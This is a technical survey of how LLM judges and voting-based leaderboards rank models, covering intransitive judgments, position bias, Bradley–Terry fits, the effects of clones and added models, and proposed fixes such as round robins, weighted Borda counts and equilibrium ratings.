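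GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of true cycles doesn't make it a good judge, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts.

After averaging over all prompts, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models, but some soft intransitivity remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

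Xu and colleagues then ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the anchor. On average, 61% of the models kept the same position between any two rankings, but only 20% kept it in all 20. Xu and colleagues attribute the changes to intransitivity, but chance must account for some of them. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% can have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and Qwen1.5 72B and Claude 3 Sonnet were only 0.9 points apart on AlpacaEval's own leaderboard. Counting unchanged positions is also a strict test, since one model that moves up four places moves four others down one place.

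### The part played by position bias

Many judges favor the answer in a particular position, usually the first, when they can't tell which is better. If an evaluator shows each pair once in random order, such a judge's close comparisons are effectively random, and three random results among three models form a cycle one time in four. Averaging over both orders turns most of these results into ties. That prevents many cycles, but A can still tie with B and B with C while A beats C.

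Xu and colleagues separated out the prompts on which the judge preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. For the closely matched group, GPT-4-Turbo did so on 217 prompts, and its verdicts were intransitive on only one of them, compared with 67 (11%) of the other 588. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, position bias affected over 96% of prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of intransitivity, but in the closely matched group only one prompt supports this.

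Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44%, depending on the group. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's, because many of that judge's preferences became ties. Averaging the two orders also helped prevent cycles between whole models. When Xu and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

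Changing the judge's instructions helped less. Giving it a checklist of questions about each answer reduced intransitive prompts in the closely matched group from 68 to 64. Asking it to reason before deciding made it more consistent between the two answer orders but raised the number of intransitive prompts to 153.

### Tests with later judges

Later studies report rates from zero to 68%, largely because they count different things. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate, with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge. Its rate is the share of answers that belong to any group linked by contradictory preferences, so a few contradictions can add many answers to the count. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted sets of at least four answers that contain a contradiction, and found that most contradictions came from ties. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, adding up its probabilities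 from both orders of the answers and choosing the most likely outcome cut the rate from 15.2% to 4.4%.

True cycles are rarer in most of the newer tests:

- Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compare school texts and student essays. The rate of true cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts. Contradictions in which two pairs tied and the third didn't made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples.
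- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested four judges, including GPT-5-mini, on summaries of news articles. At most 1.7% of triples formed a cycle.
- *HumorRank* (2026) compares nine models at writing jokes and finds no cycles between models, with either of two judges on either of two benchmarks.
- Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples when four older judges rated the coherence of summaries. Across all their criteria, between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle. That is less alarming than it sounds, because eight summaries make 56 triples per document.

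The low rates partly reflect how these studies treat position bias. Zarei and colleagues counted only triples in which the judge preferred the same summary in each pair when the order was swapped. In the worst cases, that left 117 to 161 of 800 triples. Cycles remain common for some judges and tasks. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

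The strongest evidence against a single ranking comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). They asked seven open models to choose repeatedly between jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than random noise around one ranking could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. But the models were not judging other models' answers, and a statistically significant violation may be too small to change the order of a leaderboard.

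Brocai and Becker explain why many contradictions do little harm. In a Bradley–Terry fit, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data) by the gap between the competitors, which is about 0.12 for 20 Elo points and 2.3 for 400. Contradictions mostly involve close pairs, where both results are nearly equally likely. Across their twelve combinations of judge and text collection, less intransitive judges tended to reproduce the human ranking better, but not to a statistically significant degree. Consistency on pairs that were far apart was a much better predictor of agreement with the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. This is less reassuring for a leaderboard of leading models, where people often care most about the close pairs.

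### Round robins and Swiss-style matching

Xu and colleagues' first remedy is a *round robin*, in which every model is compared with every other on every prompt. They then fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results, using the judge's probabilities as fractional wins. The preferences are still intransitive, but the ranking no longer depends on a single opponent. In the cycle example, this method gives all three models the same rating. In the soft example, with equal numbers of comparisons, it ranks them A, B, C.

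After an adjustment for answer length, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking was 82.1% for AlpacaEval and 86.3% for Xu and colleagues' round robin. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so AlpacaEval put 17 pairs in the wrong order and the round robin put 13. Without the length adjustment, the counts were 35 and 30. Correcting for length therefore helped far more than replacing the anchor.

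A round robin is expensive, so Xu and colleagues also designed a cheaper method based on Swiss-system tournaments, which pair players with similar records. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model meets a randomly chosen ranked model on all the prompts.
2. The evaluator refits the Bradley–Terry strengths with the new results.
3. The new model meets the closest model in estimated strength that it hasn't met yet.
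4. The evaluator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the new model has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

| Method | Model pairings to rank 20 models | Pairings to add a 21st | Prompt comparisons to add a 21st |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single anchor | 19 | 1 | 805 |
| Swiss-style | 65 | 5 | 4,025 |
| Round robin | 190 | 20 | 16,100 |

Each prompt comparison took four calls to the judge, so the full round robin needed about 612,000 calls. In tests on random subsets of the models, without the length adjustment, the Swiss-style method agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the round robin did, and both agreed with it better than AlpacaEval did.

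A round robin also shows how common cycles are. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the *coefficient of consistency*, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. For 20 models, the maximum is 330 of the 1,140 triples, so 33 cycles would give a coefficient of 0.9. The coefficient uses only the winner of each pairing, so it misses soft intransitivity. It also doesn't measure stability, since a judge that drew a new random ranking for each run and followed it perfectly would score 1 every time.

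### Whether averaging makes an anchor good enough

Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges contradict themselves on single prompts, but argue that transitivity is "sufficiently valid when averaged across the full benchmark". Their results mostly support this. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, rankings based on an anchor had an average correlation of 0.480 with the human ranking, against 0.495 for the full comparison, and needed less than a tenth of the judgments.

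The gain from a round robin thus depends heavily on the anchor it replaces, and would have been much larger had the anchor been o3, the strongest model in that study. AlpacaEval's anchor, GPT-4 Turbo, was also near the top of Xu and colleagues' 20 models, and the models' win rates against it ranged from 5.8% to 57.5%. Some of the improvement they found probably came from more informative opponents, which a mid-ranking anchor could have provided with far fewer judgments. For three models, comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside anchor, so there is little reason not to do it.

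Averaging doesn't help if the averages themselves are intransitive, as in the example with code, fiction and facts. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo can misrank players even in games that have a clear order and no cycles. In the soft example, if evaluators often compare A and B with C but rarely with each other, the Elo fit puts B about 35 points above A, although A beats B 60% of the time.

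### Ratings with more than one number per model

Another approach is to give each model more parameters. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes multidimensional Elo, which adds a list of coordinates to each rating. With two coordinates, a and b, and ratings r in natural units, the log-odds that model i beats model j are

ri − rj + (ai × bj − bi × aj)

The term in brackets can represent a cycle. In the three-model cycle, all the ratings are equal. If the models' coordinates are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.68, the formula gives 60% for each result. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes the usual method, which fits the Elo ratings first and then uses the coordinates to explain what the ratings leave unexplained.

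Adding coordinates improves the fit but makes the rating harder to use. A model can be expected to lose to one with a lower rating. The coordinates don't correspond to skills such as coding or fiction, because rotating all the points together doesn't change any prediction. Estimating them also takes results from many different pairings, which a benchmark with one anchor doesn't have.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, give each model one average strength but let the models' performances vary together. The chance that one model beats another depends on the difference in their average strengths divided by how much the difference in their performances varies. This can reproduce some soft intransitivity but never a cycle, because the model with the higher average is always the favorite. The approach adds m(m + 1)/2 parameters for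 m models, or 210 for 20 models, and different sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. Ameli and colleagues add constraints to make the estimates stable, and interpret measures of how different two models are, which have unique values.

Chawla and colleagues instead fit several complete rankings. Their model picks one ranking with a certain probability, then uses that ranking's Bradley–Terry strengths to predict the choice, allowing for some random answers. This approach predicted choices outside the fitted data better than a single ranking did. Ordinary rankings are also easier to interpret than coordinates, though someone still has to work out what each one represents. On simulated data, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five. A leaderboard using it would give each model several ratings instead of one, and readers would have to decide which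 ranking matters to them.

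## How duplicates and unrelated models change a ranking

Adding a model can reverse the order of two others even when every verdict between those two stays the same. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision, has two conditions that would rule this out. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the order of A and B to depend only on how A and B compare with each other. *Independence of clones*, a narrower condition, requires the ranking to stay the same when someone adds a *clone*, a model that behaves the same as one already in the pool, or nearly so. Average win rates and Bradley–Terry ratings meet neither condition.

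### How a weaker version of a model can lift it

Suppose a judge ranks three models, from best to worst, as B, A, C on 55% of prompts and as A, C, B on the other 45%. If the pool contains only A and B, B wins on 55% of prompts and leads by 35 Elo points. The evaluator then adds C and compares every pair equally often.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
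| B | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| C | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

A now has the higher average. The Bradley–Terry fit to these results puts A about 92 points above B, which implies that A should win 63% of their comparisons, but it still wins only 45%.

C ranks directly below A on every prompt, as a smaller or older version of A might. A always beats C but B often loses to it, so adding C to the pool helps A. Adding exact copies of A would help B here. Each copy adds a 50% result to A's record, because the two tie on average, and a 55% result to B's. This moves the ranking back toward the head-to-head result. Once the pool has nine identical copies of A, counting the original, B is ahead again with 55% against A's 54.5%.

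It isn't obvious which order is right. Someone choosing only between A and B should probably take B, which is better on most prompts. But C provides some evidence for A. On 45% of prompts, C ranks between A and B, which suggests that A's lead there is large, while no model ranks between them on the prompts that B wins. However, this evidence depends on which models are in the pool, and developers decide which models to submit.

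### The link to the Borda count

When every pair of models has been compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models by average win rate, even if it predicts individual pairs badly. This is because the fit sets the ratings so that each model's expected total of wins equals its actual total. If A is rated higher than B, A's expected win rate is higher than B's against every other model, and A is expected to win more than half of its comparisons with B. A's expected total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total.

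This is also the order given by the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the two orders match given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. They were studying chatbots trained on people's preferences, where the data usually leave out something that affected the verdict, such as who gave it. The fit then averages over whatever is missing, which in the example with A, B and C is the kind of prompt.

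*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* proves the same link for a limited number of votes, provided that every pair has the same number. If some pairs have more votes than others, the order can change again. For example, B regains its lead if the evaluator compares A with B more than four and a half times as often as each of the other two pairs. The ratings then depend on how often each pair was compared as well as on which models are in the pool, which is one reason Arena reweights its votes.

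If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, adding duplicates or unrelated models does not change the true difference in strength between A and B, and with enough votes the fit recovers it. The stronger of the two is more likely than the weaker to beat any given opponent, so its average chance of winning is higher in every balanced pool. A change in their order must then come either from misfit, as in the example, or from too few votes, and more votes fix only the second problem.

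### Mean win rate in HELM

The same effect appears in benchmarks that don't use a judge to compare answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022, tests models on many tasks and several measures, including accuracy and robustness. To combine scores in different units, HELM ranked models by *mean win rate*, the chance that a model scores higher than a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task.

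*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie because each wins 10 of its 18 comparisons. A fourth model is then added, ranked directly below model 2 on every task. Model 2 beats it nine times and model 1 beats it six times, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but its rankings give 16.) As with A and C, adding a slightly worse near-copy of a model improved that model's position in the ranking.

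Zhang and Hardt tested how much adding models can reorder the others on eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, including three from HELM and seven from HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. On each benchmark, they ranked the top 20% of models against one another, then searched the remaining 80% for the group that would change that order most when added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the list. On one HEIM benchmark, 40% of the pairs of models changed order.

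These are the worst cases the search found, since it picked additions to disrupt the ranking, but it may have missed worse ones. The lists were also short. HEIM had 26 models, so its top 20% is about five, and half the length of that list is two places. The stronger finding is that benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently from one another tended to be more sensitive to added models, with a correlation of 0.61. If every task ranked the models in the same order, adding models could not change that order.

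Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Arrow* that adding just one model can reverse the order of others. They used HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. For high school world history, they took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and averaged each model's ranks on accuracy, speed and shortness of answers. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind the other two. The Llama model was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place but didn't change GPT-3.5's. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

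#### What it would take to avoid this

No formula for combining rankings can fix the problem in every case. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no rule can guarantee independence of irrelevant alternatives along with three modest requirements. The rule must produce a consistent ranking from any combination of votes, put A above B when every voter does, and not simply copy one voter. In a benchmark, the models are the candidates and the tasks or measures are the voters.

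Averaging the scores themselves avoids the problem, because a model's mean score does not depend on which other models were tested. Stanford CRFM reports results this way on HELM Arabic, a later leaderboard in the same family. But a mean treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with widely spread scores can then dominate the ranking, and that developers gain most by working on the tasks that are easiest to improve on.

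Another option is to decide each pair separately by majority vote. This satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example with A, B and C, it gives the order B, A, C, and B stays ahead of A if C is removed. But majorities can form cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects when they searched groups of three accuracy and efficiency measures.

They also identified conditions that prevent cycles. The easiest to picture is *single-peakedness*, which means that the models can be arranged along a line so that scores on each measure peak at one point and fall on either side of it. If the line runs from small models to large ones, speed might peak at the small end, accuracy at the large end, and some other measures in between. The condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and failed for at least one subject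 in the other 59%. An evaluator can check for it before choosing a rule.

### Adding and removing models in Arena's data

Developers often release several related models, and all of them may end up in one pool. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured the effect on rankings using a public dataset of just over 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. They fitted the ratings with and without each model family, then compared the order of the remaining models.

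Including or excluding a family moved other models by one to four places. The Claude family had the largest effect on many of them, probably because its strongest member was in about 14,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 for the next most active model. Some models also ranked higher when the rest of their family was in the pool. Claude 3 Sonnet and a variant of Gemma 2 9B each gained two places this way. We would expect this from the example with A and C, although these results alone don't show that the same effect is the cause.

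Removing a family also removes many votes, which can change a ranking by chance. Fleisig and colleagues therefore removed the same number of comparisons at random. This explained some of the movement, but the gains that some models got from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than any from random removal. They also tested single models, and for 38% of the models in the pool, adding or removing one other model produced a bigger gain than random removal did in five trials. However, with more than fifty models to choose from, some would beat five random draws by luck.

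#### Adding copies on purpose

In the same study, Fleisig and colleagues tested how far someone could raise a chosen model in the ranking by adding copies of an unrelated one. The most useful model to copy is one that the chosen model usually beats but its close rivals usually don't. For each of the 55 models, they found the best model to copy and added up to ten copies, each with the same results as the original against every opponent.

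The largest gain was 15 places, for a model that went from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.74. Models with many others rated just above them moved most, since a small rise in rating takes them past several at once.

Real copies would probably help less than the simulated ones. The simulation repeated the original votes, including any lucky wins, while a newly submitted copy would collect new votes. A typical model in this dataset took part in about 3,600 comparisons, so ten copies of one would increase the number of votes by about a third. A platform could refuse to list so many similar models. The same gain would also take many more comparisons on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, because the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

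#### Giving less weight to models near the bottom

As a defense, Fleisig and colleagues adapted a variant of the Borda count that gives 1/r points to the candidate ranked in place r, so the order of candidates near the bottom hardly matters. Nauru uses this variant in its elections, and adding candidates seems to work far less well there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count.

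In the version for AI models, the evaluator first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head, then gives each win by the model ranked r the weight (1 − β) + β/r. With β at 0, this is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and with β at 1, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the top model.

| β | Largest gain from copies, in places | Average gain | Pairs of models, out of 1,485, that the weighting alone reorders |
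|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | none |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the method prevents the most extreme jumps without making copies less useful on average. A β of 0.5 is the only setting in the table that lowers both the largest and the average gain.

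The weighting also changes the ratings when no one has added a copy. At a β of 0.75, about 40 pairs of models change order. Even if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the second-ranked model would fall another 82 Elo points behind the first only because its wins count for less, so the ratings would no longer predict how often one model beats another.

### Submitting the same model several times

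Submitting copies of a model can also help its developer when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because votes are limited. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* studies a developer that submits several copies and cares only about the highest-ranked one. All the copies stay on the leaderboard, unlike variants that a developer tests privately and then drops.

Each copy of a model collects its own votes, so the copies get slightly different ratings, and the developer benefits from the highest. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Each copy also becomes a new opponent for everyone else, which may help or hurt its developer. The paper proves that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. In that case,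 an extra copy is worth submitting for any model with a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard its developer cares about.

Arena is susceptible to this strategy. When the paper was written, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place, a gap of about 56 Elo points, so small rating errors could change many models' ranks. In simulations that treated Arena's January 1, 2026 ratings as correct, one extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained little because they have fewer close competitors.

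#### Asking developers to rank their own models

The paper's remedy is a method called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. Each developer submits its models along with its own ranking of them. The platform fits Bradley–Terry ratings as usual, then lowers the rating of any model that scores above one its developer ranked higher.

Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model, X1 and X2, and ranks X1 first. If X1 gets a rating of 1480 and X2 gets 1510, the platform lowers X2 to 1480. If X1 gets 1510 and X2 gets 1480, nothing changes. In both cases the developer's best rating is X1's, so submitting the second copy didn't give the developer an extra chance at a higher rating. The platform doesn't need to know that the models are copies, which would be hard to establish if their weights are secret.

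In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing on average under this method, though a few models still rose by about two places. When developers ranked their models correctly, the final ranking was also more accurate than the ordinary one, often with dozens fewer pairs in the wrong order. It remained more accurate when the developers' rankings contained a fair amount of error.

However, developers may have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. For example, a company's closed model may be slightly better than its open one, but only the open model has a chance of winning a leaderboard. If the company ranks the closed model first and that model scores poorly by chance, the open model's rating falls too, so the company would do better to rank the open model first. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in different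 orders on different leaderboards.

A developer could also submit a wrong ranking by honest mistake, which would distort the results however many votes came in. The paper therefore proposes a version that applies the correction only when the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap.

A developer could still get around the method by submitting copies one at a time, watching how each one did, and ranking each new copy above the old ones until one got a high rating by chance. The method also does not correct misfit. If A and C came from the same developer, the developer would truthfully rank A above C. Their ratings would already agree with that order, so A would keep the lead over B that it had gained because of C.

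### Ratings based on the equilibrium of a game

Duplicate prompts can distort a ranking as much as duplicate models. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding votes on Hungarian prompts, which suited it. The added votes were all honest preferences, but they changed the mix of prompts over which the fit averages.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the 2018 paper that also proposed multidimensional Elo, suggested replacing the average with a game. One player chooses a model, and the other tries to choose a task on which that model does badly. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only its own mix of choices. Adding a copy of a task gives the player who picks tasks no new option, so it doesn't change the result.

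Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to comparisons between models, which requires three players:

- The "king" picks a model and scores when its answer beats the opponent's.
- The "rebel" picks the opposing model and scores when the king loses. It gets the lowest possible payoff for picking the same model as the king.
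- The prompt player picks the prompt and scores when one answer is clearly better than the other, whichever it is.

A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king always picked that model while the other two players kept to their equilibrium choices. At a Nash equilibrium, the models the king uses have a rating of zero, and no model is rated higher.

A game with three players can have many equilibria, and copies can affect the ranking again depending on which one is chosen. A standard method of choosing starts with each player picking all its options equally often. With one copy of A and nine of B, a player would start by picking B 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues instead measure how similar the options are and start by dividing the choices equally between distinct options, so A and B would get half each.

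The researchers tested the method on the 500 prompts of the original Arena-Hard, with 17 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Without duplicates, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. The researchers then added as many as 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. That model fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 copies but stayed first in the equilibrium rankings throughout. Its first place is weak evidence of its quality, since it was also the judge, but the test concerned only whether the ranking would change.

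#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only exact copies. Most related models and prompts in a real pool are near-copies, and for these Liu and colleagues found that the rankings changed gradually, which is reassuring but weaker than a guarantee. A new model that is unlike the others can also change the equilibrium, so the method does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

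It also requires a result for every pair of models on every prompt. With 17 models, 500 prompts and eight ratings for each comparison, that came to 544,000 ratings. Liu and colleagues say the calculation can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that scaling beyond that would be difficult. LMArena lists about 300 models, and its users rarely send the same prompt to many pairs.

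Equilibrium ratings can also ignore differences that people care about. In a simpler game, two players choose among A, B and C from the earlier example, and the prompts arrive in their usual proportions. Both players should always choose B because it beats each of the others, and adding copies of any model doesn't change that. A and C then get equal ratings because each wins 45% of its comparisons with B, even though A beats C on every prompt.

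People also disagree about whether repeated prompts are a fault. If half of all users ask for help with code, a ranking meant to serve those users should probably give code half the weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring duplicate votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory, where every vote is supposed to count. But they worry that a rating based on the most common prompts rewards developers for improving one skill and neglecting the rest, as happened in their simulations of developers trying to raise their models' Elo ratings. Equilibrium ratings, which kept the simulated models more varied, suit an evaluator who wants broad ability and doesn't trust the mix of prompts. If the prompts are a representative sample, that is a good reason to keep the average.

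### Rankings for users with different preferences

Averaging also hides disagreement between people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) constructs two populations of users who choose among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In the second, ten equal groups have ten different rankings, and everyone's favorite is a, b or c. In both populations, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f in both.

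If users try only the top three models, 40% of those in the first population will find the three models they like least, while everyone in the second will find a favorite. No method that uses only the totals for each pair can distinguish the two populations.

The paper proposes a condition called *local stability* to protect such groups. For every k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one lower-ranked model to all of the top k. The ranking a, b, c fails for the first population because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is more than the limit of a third. Local stability also limits the effect of clones. If a developer filled the top three places with copies of a, the same 40% would still prefer f, so a stable ranking would have to put a model they like in the top three.

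The evidence that real leaderboards fail this test is modest. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models from a set of LMArena votes and fitted a separate ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompts. They then simulated users whose preferences varied around one of those rankings. When users in each category were very similar, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it didn't fail. Each simulated user had one fixed ranking, whereas a real person may want one model for code and another for letters.

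The paper's own methods kept the ranking stable in all of these tests, but their proven guarantee is much weaker. For a single list of k models, up to about 16/k of users could still prefer an outside model, so the guarantee rules out nothing until k is above 16. Extending it to a full ranking multiplies that bound by four. The methods also need several comparisons from each user and choose the next pair based on that user's earlier answers, so they can't run on stored votes. A platform would have to collect its votes differently to use them.

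## How ratings move when the pool changes

Arena (formerly LMArena) added 13 models to its main text leaderboard in September 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). By November 22, the leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). In a pool that changes this quickly, a model's rating can change even if its weights stay the same. A 100-point drop may only reflect a change in where the leaderboard sets zero, or the model may be winning less often than its old rating predicts.

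### When only the zero point moves

Suppose three models have ratings of 1000, 1100 and 1200, and the leaderboard keeps the average at 1100. A fourth model then joins at 1500, which raises the average to 1200. To restore the old average, the leaderboard subtracts 100 from every rating, leaving 900, 1000, 1100 and 1400. The former leader has lost 100 points, but it is still 200 points above the weakest model and should beat it 76% of the time.

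Removing weak models has the same effect. If the leaderboard had dropped the model at 1000 instead of adding one, the average of the other two would have been 1150, and each would have lost 50 points. When developers keep releasing stronger models and the leaderboard keeps removing weak ones, the rating of any model that hasn't changed keeps falling on a scale like this.

Arena avoids the problem by fixing the score of one model. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, is always set to 1114, and every other score is relative to it. The changelog, which begins that month, lists no later change of anchor. The sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, shows scores without this step. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first there among the models of mid-2025 with 1124 points, only ten more than Arena gives Mixtral.

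Fixing one model's rating as an anchor keeps the scale steady only until someone changes the anchor. The Chinese website AITNT (2025) keeps copies of Arena's leaderboard for Chinese-language prompts. On February 27, 2025, Mixtral 8x7B was rated 1114 with a margin of error of zero, as expected for an anchor. By May 22, its rating was 1052 with a margin of 6.6 points, so it was no longer the anchor on that leaderboard. Three other Mistral models had also fallen by about 62 points, and the gaps between the four had changed by less than a point. Someone who followed only one of these models could have mistaken this shift in the scale for a large decline in the model.

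Arena publishes its past leaderboards, so readers can check whether the gaps between models' ratings changed. If the ratings of all the old models moved by the same amount, only the zero point changed.

### Four causes of a real change

The rating gaps between old models can change because a new model's results don't fit the rating model. Suppose A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other and have equal ratings. A new model, C, then beats A 60% of the time and B 80% of the time. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A 49 points above B. With A as the anchor, B's rating falls by 49 points, although B still wins half of its comparisons with A. An evaluator can identify this cause by refitting the ratings without C, which would make A and B equal again.

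The prompts may also have changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of non-English prompts on Chatbot Arena rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose a model beats its rival 65% of the time in English and 45% of the time in other languages. With the 2023 mix it wins 60.2% of all comparisons, a lead of 72 Elo points. With the 2025 mix it wins 56.3%, a lead of 44 points. The lead shrinks by 28 points even though neither model has changed. Separate ratings for English and non-English prompts would show that the gap within each group stayed the same.

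Different voters can change the ratings too. Arena's video leaderboards used to include votes from members of a Discord community on videos that other people had requested, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. On most of Arena's other leaderboards, voters have always written their own prompts, so new voters usually bring new prompts and the two effects are hard to separate. A website redesign could also change both the voters and the prompts. LMArena (2025) compared votes from before and after Arena launched a new interface on May 27, 2025.

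Finally, a company may have changed the model behind an unchanged name, as in the GPT-4 case that LMSYS investigated in 2023. The newer version of GPT-4 scored 49 points lower than the older one, while the newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored six points higher. If a shift in voters or prompts had caused GPT-4's fall, it would probably have lowered the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo as well, so a real difference between the two GPT-4 versions is more likely, though not proven.

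The usual remedy is to rate each version separately. Arena does this even when the same model runs on different hosts. In September 2025, it created separate entries for copies of ByteDance's image generator Seedream 4 that ran on another company's platform. Arena can also discard old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

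### Linking old and new models

Two models that have never been compared directly can still have ratings on the same scale if they share opponents. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 150, the rating model puts A 250 points above C. This method, called *linking*, can compare models released years apart, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them.

The results form a graph in which each model is a point and a line joins any two models that have been compared. If the old models were compared only with each other, and so were the new models, the graph has two separate pieces. Adding 500 points to every rating in one piece wouldn't change the prediction for any pair that has been compared, so the results can't show the rating gap between the pieces. A few comparisons between the pieces are enough to estimate it, provided each side wins at least once. If one side wins them all, the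 size of the gap remains unknown, as it does for any undefeated model.

The connection can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose an evaluator uses 500 comparisons to measure a gap of 1,200 Elo points. The stronger model should lose about one comparison in 1,001, and the formula gives a standard error of about 246 points. Even this understates the uncertainty, because the stronger model has a 61% chance of winning all 500 comparisons, in which case there is no finite estimate.

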